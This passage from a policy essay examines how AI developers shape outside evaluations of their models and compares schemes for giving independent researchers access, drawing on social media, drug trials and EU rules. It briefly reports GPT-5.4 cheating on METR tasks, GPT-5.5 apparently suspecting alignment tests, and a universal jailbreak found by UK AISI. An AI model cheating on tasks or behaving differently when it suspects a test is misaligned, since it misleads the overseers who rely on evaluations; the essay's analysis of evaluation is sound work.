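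Researchers have studied company influence for longer in social media and medicine, so those fields offer better evidence on the individual steps.

### Choosing the people and the questions

In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the US election. The project's observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, spent more than 500 hours watching meetings and interviewed 41 people. He published his assessment in *Science* as "Independence by Permission" and explained it to Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023).

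The selection process doesn't seem to have produced a team friendly to Meta. Some of the academics were longtime critics of the company, and Wagner found the team's work rigorous and trustworthy. However, the academics already had connections to Social Science One, an earlier project for sharing Facebook data, so one could argue that Meta had vetted them.

Meta had more influence over the questions. The academics controlled the study design and the interpretation of the results, but Meta wouldn't let them invent new features that might reduce polarization. They could test simple changes, such as switching some users to a chronological feed, or study what happened when people deactivated their accounts, but they couldn't learn whether a better design would help.

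The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, because another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. But former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more.

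Even the order of the papers may have helped the company. Meta's researchers recommended finishing four of the 17 planned papers first, all of them experiments, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The experiments were the easiest to analyze, which was a good practical reason to start with them, and the academics agreed. Still, the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization when 13 papers were yet to come.

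This is detailed evidence of how a company can shape honest research, but it comes from one project and has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much the results changed. The academics also had more control over their text than many AI evaluators have, and the influence could be greater where the developer must approve the report.

Medicine gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion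 (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies had favorable conclusions, the second ratio would mean that 67 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies had them.

Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), so a reader who looked only for sloppy methods would have missed the difference. But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers thought sponsors could influence a study, including the framing of its questions and selective reporting.

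The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong, because Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Companies may also sponsor trials of the drugs they most expect to work, which would explain part of the difference without any distortion.

The comparison with AI is also loose. Many manufacturers run their sponsored trials themselves, which is closer to a developer testing its own model than to a developer inviting an outside nonprofit. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides a closer comparison. Results favored the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry and in 85 of 106 (80%) funded by industry and others together. A second funder may therefore help, although heavily cited trials are unusual and joint funders may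 choose different questions.

### Stopping the work and approving the text

A company that can stop a study may be able to influence its result. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) obtained the documents of 42 Danish trials with industry involvement for *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*. In 23 of them (55%), the company could stop the trial for any reason. In eight, it could definitely look at the data while the trial was running.

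A 2010 review found that trials stopped early because the treatment seemed to work exaggerated its effect by 29% compared with trials of the same treatment that weren't stopped early. An AI developer would have more reason to stop an evaluation that was going badly, but the bias would arise in the same way, because the decision to stop would depend on the findings.

For AI, this step has less support than the others. Longpre and colleagues don't describe a selected evaluator who lost access over an unfavorable finding. The only suspension they describe in any detail is that of the artist who tested Midjourney, who was working independently. An evaluator might also soften a report to avoid being suspended, but the paper doesn't measure that.

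Control over publication is easier to document. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for industry-supported trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those (86%) the company had the right to disapprove or at least review the manuscript.

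Those two rights are very different, but the wording was often too ambiguous to tell them apart, so 86% is not the share of trials with a veto. In the smaller Danish sample, the company could delay publication in 50% of trials, and investigators had to comply with its comments in 31%.

Kasenda and colleagues didn't examine whether companies had used these rights, but their counts allow a rough check. Researchers published 240 of the 393 trials with a restriction (61%) and 28 of the 39 without one (72%). With only 39 trials in the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

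Of 268 published trials with an agreement the researchers could read, 197 (74%) didn't mention it in the journal article. Another 25 articles implied that the authors were free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them included a restriction. The protocols are more than 20 years old, so reporting may have improved since then.

The disclosures that OpenAI recommends for evaluation reports don't include who chose the evaluator, who paid or who approved the text. METR was much more open in June 2026, when it included a note about OpenAI's right of approval, but other evaluators won't necessarily do the same.

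### How accurate reports can mislead

Suppose evaluators complete 100 evaluations and 30 of them find a serious problem. All 70 favorable reports appear, but half of the adverse ones stay unpublished. Readers then see

15 / (15 + 70) = 18%

adverse reports instead of 30%. Every published report could be accurate, so checking each one more carefully wouldn't correct the figure.

Something similar happened with antidepressants. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their later-stage trials to get a drug approved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared those results with the published articles for 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials had an article that agreed with the FDA, but only 7 of the other 15 did.

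The drug vilazodone is the clearest case. The FDA's files contained two positive and five negative trials, but journals published only the two positive ones, so a doctor who read every published trial would have seen no negative results.

Reporting was worse for 12 older antidepressants, where only 11% of the negative trials had an accurate article. If AI developers published adverse evaluations at that rate, readers in the invented example would see about 3 adverse reports out of 73, or 4%.

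These figures cover a single class of drugs, so they're a poor guide to how often AI developers suppress findings. But they show that selective reporting can be severe in a field with peer review and strict regulation. Its consequences can also be smaller than the number of missing trials suggests. The newer drugs still worked, but their average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's files, compared with 0.29 in the journals, on a standard scale for comparing treatments.

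Turner and colleagues could measure the bias because the FDA had a complete list. Readers of AI evaluations usually don't have one. In the invented example, readers would only need to know that 100 evaluations had taken place to work out that 15 were missing and that the true share of adverse findings was between 15% and 30%.

### What selected evaluators can still show

Evaluators selected by developers do publish unfavorable findings. OpenAI itself cites a test in which UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It also cites a test in which Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But its reasoning showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% in a control condition, so this suspicion may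 explain the correct answers.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 is a more ambiguous example. The model seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but METR found that it had cheated on some of them. When those successes were excluded, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The cheating is embarrassing for OpenAI, but the lower estimate makes the model look less dangerous.

These cases show that selected evaluators can criticize a developer. But we can't use them to estimate how often a developer blocks criticism, because OpenAI chose the examples. UK AISI is a government body, so it probably risks less by annoying OpenAI than a small nonprofit does. Even in UK AISI's test, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the jailbreak had to work on.

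OpenAI says outside labs do open-ended testing with their own methods. For gpt-oss, its model with published weights, it instead asked assessors to review OpenAI's own experiments, because few outsiders have the infrastructure to run them. The assessors couldn't check the results by repeating the work, but readers can see where they and OpenAI disagreed, because OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

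OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the results removes the most direct incentive to please the company. But evaluators can still hope for another contract, and even those who take no money may need the developer's permission to test the next model.

Developers also argue that deep access requires trust, and the Meta project partly supports this argument. The academics ran experiments that would probably have been impossible without the company. But because they refused its money, they never got the raw data, which Meta normally gives only to people on its payroll. Getting it would have meant giving up some independence. They also had to find their own funds for research assistants and a public relations firm, an expense many researchers couldn't afford.

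An evaluator can have a lot of access and little independence, or the reverse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw. An unselected researcher with a paid account is free to publish and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A selected evaluator has an 80% chance of finding it. Neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there.

| Evaluator | Chance that readers learn of an existing flaw | Chance that the flaw exists if readers hear of none |
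|---|---|---|
| Unselected, free to publish | 20% | 44% |
| Selected, developer blocks half of adverse findings | 40% | 38% |
| Selected, free to publish | 80% | 17% |

The selected evaluator is more useful than the outsider even if the developer blocks half of the adverse findings, but not if it blocks more than three-quarters. Hearing of no flaw from either of these first two evaluators is not very reassuring, because the chance that the flaw exists has barely fallen from 50%. Combining deep access with freedom to publish brings the biggest improvement, so the terms of the embedded agreements matter a great deal.

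Outside researchers may also look in places the developer didn't think of. Longpre and colleagues list many weaknesses that such researchers found in released models, from adversarial prompts to ways of removing safety training through a developer's own fine-tuning service. But they accept that rigorous research needs deeper access than developers of closed models usually give.

### How to read an evaluation report

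A reader can't calculate an evaluator's independence, but six questions will show where the developer could have influenced the result:

- Who chose the evaluator? It helps to know whether the evaluator has criticized this developer before, and whether anyone else had a say in the choice.
- Who paid? Future contracts and free access can matter as much as the fee.
- Which version did the evaluator test, and for how long? A short test of an early version is weak evidence that the released product is safe.
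- What did the developer refuse? The evaluator may not know what else was available, as the episode with Meta's network data shows.
- Who approved the text? If the developer wrote a summary, the evaluator's own report is usually a better source. When the first Meta papers appeared, the Meta executive Nick Clegg made claims about them that both Wagner and *Science* thought went too far.
- Can anyone else repeat the work? A result on a public model is easier to check than one on a version that only the developer has.

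OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is a good test case because the company answered most of these questions in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes tested o3 before its release, and OpenAI published findings from outside testers in the model's system card.

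| Question | Answer for o3 |
|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators? | OpenAI decided who got early access |
| Who paid? | OpenAI paid private evaluators "in some instances" |
| Which version, and for how long? | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; more than two weeks at most |
| What did OpenAI refuse? | No one could fine-tune the model without safety checks or examine its weights |
| Who approved the text? | OpenAI, for results from before the release |
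| Can anyone repeat it? | Partly, on the released model |

The access was fairly deep, because at least one evaluator could use a helpful-only version or a base model, but it was short. OpenAI selected "more than two weeks" for the longest continuous access any evaluator had, not "more than three weeks", which was also an option. The survey doesn't record whether anyone asked for the kinds of access OpenAI didn't grant, so it may be unfair to say that OpenAI refused them.

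OpenAI capped the evaluators' usage, though at higher limits than ordinary customers had. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the end. A cap could therefore make a model look less capable even if the developer did not alter the report.

OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in the system card, though it showed evaluators its summaries before publishing them. OpenAI supplied these answers itself, and readers have to take most of them on trust. They are still more informative than those of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which preferred not to name its evaluators.

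Unfavorable findings in the o3 system card are therefore stronger evidence than reassuring ones. If Pattern Labs found that the model could help with part of a cyberattack, that deserves a lot of weight, because OpenAI published it despite having a reason to leave it out. If Apollo found no sign of scheming, that is weaker evidence, because Apollo had at most a few weeks, its usage may have been capped, and OpenAI controlled the summary. The best way to check a reassuring result is to look for later tests of the released model, which evaluators may publish without OpenAI's approval.

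## Access that the developer does not decide alone

When a developer picks its own evaluators, readers are left wondering whom it turned away. Several arrangements take part of that decision away from the developer. A safe harbor protects any researcher who follows the rules. A university or regulator can choose the researchers, or a law or code can require the developer to admit outsiders on stated terms.

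### A safe harbor for good-faith research

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make a legal and a technical commitment to researchers. Under the legal commitment, the developer promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It also waives the terms that would forbid the work, and if someone else takes a researcher to court, it makes known that she acted in good faith. Under the technical commitment, the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and restores any it suspends by mistake.

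Both halves would cover every kind of output the usage policy forbids. The student could therefore test requests about fraud or harassment as well as weapons, and the developer couldn't exclude her study to avoid embarrassment.

In return, she would have to meet some conditions, most of them borrowed from computer security:

- She tests only the systems that the policy includes.
- She reports vulnerabilities promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
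- She doesn't disrupt the service or harm its users.
- She stays away from other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, she stops testing, reports it and deletes her copies.

The reporting rule fits jailbreaks a little awkwardly. A security flaw is usually one identifiable mistake, but if 10% of the student's 20,000 attempts succeed, she has 2,000 harmful answers. Reporting each method would make more sense than reporting each answer. She should also report each method early, because the 90 days presumably run separately for each report. If she reported one method on January 11, 2027 and another on March 1, she could publish the first from April 11 and the second from May 30.

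In the legal half of their proposal, Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. If the company and the researcher disagreed, the researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court.

Courts are far too slow to deal with suspended accounts, so the technical half needs someone else to decide these cases. One option is for trusted institutions to approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The authors suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, help assemble a network of universities and nonprofits. They cite Meta as a precedent because it gave researchers access to user data through the University of Michigan. They admit that a company could undermine the system by accepting very few partners or excluding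 its critics.

Under the other option, the developer would still decide, but it would have to publish its criteria, answer applications within a fixed time and give reasons for its decisions. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days.

With both halves in place, the student wouldn't need a friend at Anthropic. She could register her plan, pay about $460 for the single-turn study and its grading, and start. The developer would pay for the reviews, and a sponsoring university would risk its own access if she misbehaved. The safeguard classifiers could stay on, since the proposed commitments don't require the developer to remove them.

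A developer can't promise a researcher immunity from prosecution. Generating some kinds of content is illegal in some places even for red teaming, particularly with image and video models, and only governments can change that.

### What seven companies offered

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere to see how far these developers were from sharing decisions about researcher access.

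| What the researchers looked for | Companies that offered it, at least in part |
|---|---|
| More access than the model's final outputs | OpenAI, Meta |
| Legal protection | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, mostly for security research |
| An account of how the company enforces its policy | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| A reason when it blocks a request | Google, Inflection |
| An appeal against enforcement | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |

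No company combined a public description of its enforcement, reasons for individual decisions, and an appeals process. OpenAI described its enforcement and allowed appeals but gave users no significant reason for its decisions. Inflection gave some reasons and allowed appeals but published little about how it enforced its rules. A researcher would struggle to write a good appeal to either company because she wouldn't know what she had done or what standard the company had applied.

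The comparison covers the companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice. The authors thought OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. To their knowledge, Midjourney suspended researchers most often, even though it had an appeals process.

Adoption since then has been uneven. OpenAI has extended its legal promise to some model research and Anthropic has started paying for certain new jailbreaks, but Cohere has tightened its rules.

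Anthropic's disclosure policy also kept the clause that the authors most wanted companies to drop, which gives Anthropic the sole right to judge whether research was in good faith. The Anthropic disclosure program that closed in May 2026 is nevertheless listed as protected by HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor for security research. That is odd, because HackerOne advises organizations not to judge good faith unilaterally. Researchers therefore still need to read a program's policy, even if its page carries a safe harbor badge.

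### Bad actors who claim to be researchers

A developer could object that criminals would also call themselves researchers. Klyman and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is a challenge for the technical safe harbor, but they answer that protection depends on what people do. A self-described researcher who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure policy loses protection, so the company can still act against her.

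The Knight First Amendment Institute post adds that the current rules discourage honest researchers from studying jailbreaks but do not stop criminals, who look for them regardless of the terms of service.

This answer is convincing for the legal half, because a lawsuit can wait until the facts are clear and the company loses little by promising not to sue people who turn out to have behaved well. It is less convincing for the technical half, because a suspension has to be fast to be useful. If the developer must establish bad faith before closing an account, a criminal may get what he wanted first.

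Here is an invented example. A developer flags 50 accounts whose owners say they are researchers, and 10 of them are lying. If it suspends all 50 and takes 30 days over each appeal, the genuine researchers lose

40 × 30 = 1,200 days

of access between them. If it leaves every account open during the review, the 10 liars get 300 more days. But if it suspends first and decides within two days, the researchers lose only 80 days and the liars gain nothing.

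The speed of the review may matter more than whether the suspension comes before or after it. This is a good reason to register studies in advance, because a reviewer can compare 20,000 prompts with a plan much faster than she can investigate a stranger. A patient criminal could register a plausible plan, but he would still be using the public model with its filters on, so the safe harbor would mainly give him more time before someone stops him.

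That extra time could be dangerous if he were working on a biological weapon. A developer might reasonably exclude a few such topics and send researchers who study them through its verified programs instead. The same caution would be hard to justify for insults or phishing emails.

Longpre and colleagues expect the benefits of wider participation to outweigh the risks of misuse, but they acknowledge that others may disagree and that the question needs more empirical work. They also see a tension between admitting more researchers and ensuring that they all follow the disclosure rules. Longpre pointed out in his talk that the security field has used similar rules for decades. That experience is encouraging, but unlike most software flaws, a jailbreak may be impossible for the developer to patch within 90 days.

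### Researchers chosen by a regulator

Klyman and colleagues want governments to mandate safe harbors if companies don't adopt them, and cite the European Union's rules on social media research as a precedent. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further than a safe harbor because it lets a public authority decide who gets access.

The article covers very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. If she qualifies, the coordinator of the country where the company is established names her a "vetted researcher" and requires the company to provide the data. Her project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or assess what the company does about them.

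To qualify, the student must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must also show that her project needs the data, that she can protect it, and that she will publish the results free of charge. The affiliation rule would exclude her if she continued the project alone after graduating, as OpenAI's credit program would. A separate provision on publicly accessible data does not require affiliation.

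The company can't refuse outright, but it has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request. It can do this only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide. In the Meta election project, by contrast, academics had nobody to appeal to when Meta refused their request for data on who followed whom.

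Article 40 doesn't help the student test jailbreaks, because it gives access to a platform's data, not to an AI model. She could instead use it to study how jailbreak prompts spread on a social network.

A system for models similar to the one for platform data would help a researcher a lot, since a regulator could approve her study even if the developer disliked it. The main risk with platform data is to users' privacy, and secure storage can reduce it. But a less restricted model can produce new harmful material each time someone uses it, so the regulator would need to supervise the work as well as vet the researcher. Taxpayers would pay for the vetting and supervision, and the developer would pay to provide the access.

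### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU does set terms for outside access to models, in its voluntary Code of Practice. Developers can sign the code as a way to comply with the extra duties that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". In practice, these are the most capable models. The drafters assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

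Signatories have to involve independent external evaluators at two stages. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the final version kept the first requirement, mandatory external evaluation, despite earlier discussions about removing it.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluators | The developer | The developer, using published criteria |
| Models | Adequate access, with the least restricted version where appropriate | The most capable released version and the least restricted one |
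| Cost of access | Not specified | Free |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Not specified |
| Main exception | A model similar to one already shown to be safe, or no qualified evaluator found | A model similar to one already shown to be safe |
| Protection | No storing or analyzing of their tests without permission | No legal or technical retaliation |

Twenty business days is about four weeks. A few months before the code appeared, the longest access OpenAI reported for any evaluator of o3 was somewhat over two weeks.

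A developer may skip the pre-release external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The terms that apply after a model's release suit the student much better. If a signatory selected her, she would get free access to the public model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, along with both models' chains of thought where these exist. She could then see whether a jailbreak failed because it confused the model or because a filter blocked it. The developer also couldn't train its models on her prompts without her permission, which matters if she wants to reuse them in a later test.

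The ban on legal and technical retaliation is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. In exchange, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. If the student reported her results on January 11, 2027, she could normally publish by February 22, about seven weeks sooner than under a 90-day rule. Under OpenAI's supplier contract, she might have to wait indefinitely.

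Her study might not qualify, however, because the code covers systemic risks. It names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers have to look for others, but a study of insults and petty fraud would probably not count. She could improve her chances by measuring how often familiar jailbreaks work on requests about cyberattacks.

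She also can't force a developer to choose her. The code requires an "adequate number" of evaluators but doesn't define it. The developer writes and applies the criteria, and the measure on access after release gives rejected applicants no appeal. The promise not to retaliate covers the evaluators, so a student who tests the model through an ordinary paid account can't safely rely on it. Still, she could quote published criteria in an application, and they would make an arbitrary rejection easier to spot.

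Each person admitted this way could do more harm than someone protected by a safe harbor, because she may have a model that refuses almost nothing. But there would be far fewer of them, and the developer could keep the riskiest version on its own hardware. The developer pays for access, but the code doesn't promise evaluators a salary, so the student would still need money to live on while she did the work.

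### Who appoints the auditor

A duty to undergo outside evaluation has less effect if the company chooses the evaluator. The EU code leaves that choice to developers, and American rules do little to limit it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, but it doesn't appoint evaluators or require companies to use them. The White House accord of September 2026 left open how independent evaluation should work, so signatories can presumably choose their own auditors.

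Neither the law nor the accord would give the student permission to test jailbreaks. If an auditing firm hired her, her rights would depend on the firm's contract. This arrangement adds little misuse risk because few people get access. The developer normally pays for it.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pool their money to pay evaluators through an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would help start. An evaluator who criticized OpenAI would then worry less about losing OpenAI's next contract. But if the companies ran the fund together, they could still avoid evaluators whom all of them disliked. To prevent this, an independent board would have to award the money, and the developers would have to give access to the evaluators it chose.

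### Templates and shared standards

Few companies will write a careful safe harbor from scratch, so a ready-made one could speed up adoption. HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor is optional, whereas its version for ordinary security research is on by default for new programs. A company that adopts the AI version can't switch it off without going through HackerOne.

Under HackerOne's guidance, protection should also apply from the start of good-faith research rather than only once a researcher submits a report, and a company shouldn't withdraw it retroactively after a disagreement. The second point would help the student because the developer would have all 20,000 prompts in its records before anyone objected.

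But the template doesn't change what a program allows people to test. If a bounty excludes jailbreaks, adopting the safe harbor doesn't bring them into scope. According to HackerOne, the template also covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on Claude and adopts the template. The bank can authorize the student to attack its chatbot, but she would be sending jailbreaks to Anthropic's model, and the bank can't waive Anthropic's usage policy, so she would need Anthropic's permission as well.

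A company that adopts the template gives up almost nothing except the right to sue people it probably wouldn't have sued anyway. The template adds little misuse risk because the company can still block prompts and close accounts. That is also its main weakness for the student, who has more to fear from a suspension than from a lawsuit.

Other standards are meant for organizations that already have access. The AI Evaluator Forum has drawn up conditions under which evaluators should work. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, described third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI in a best-practice document. Such guidance can help evaluators negotiate contracts and can make it embarrassing for a developer to offer much worse terms, but it doesn't oblige any developer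 to give a student access.
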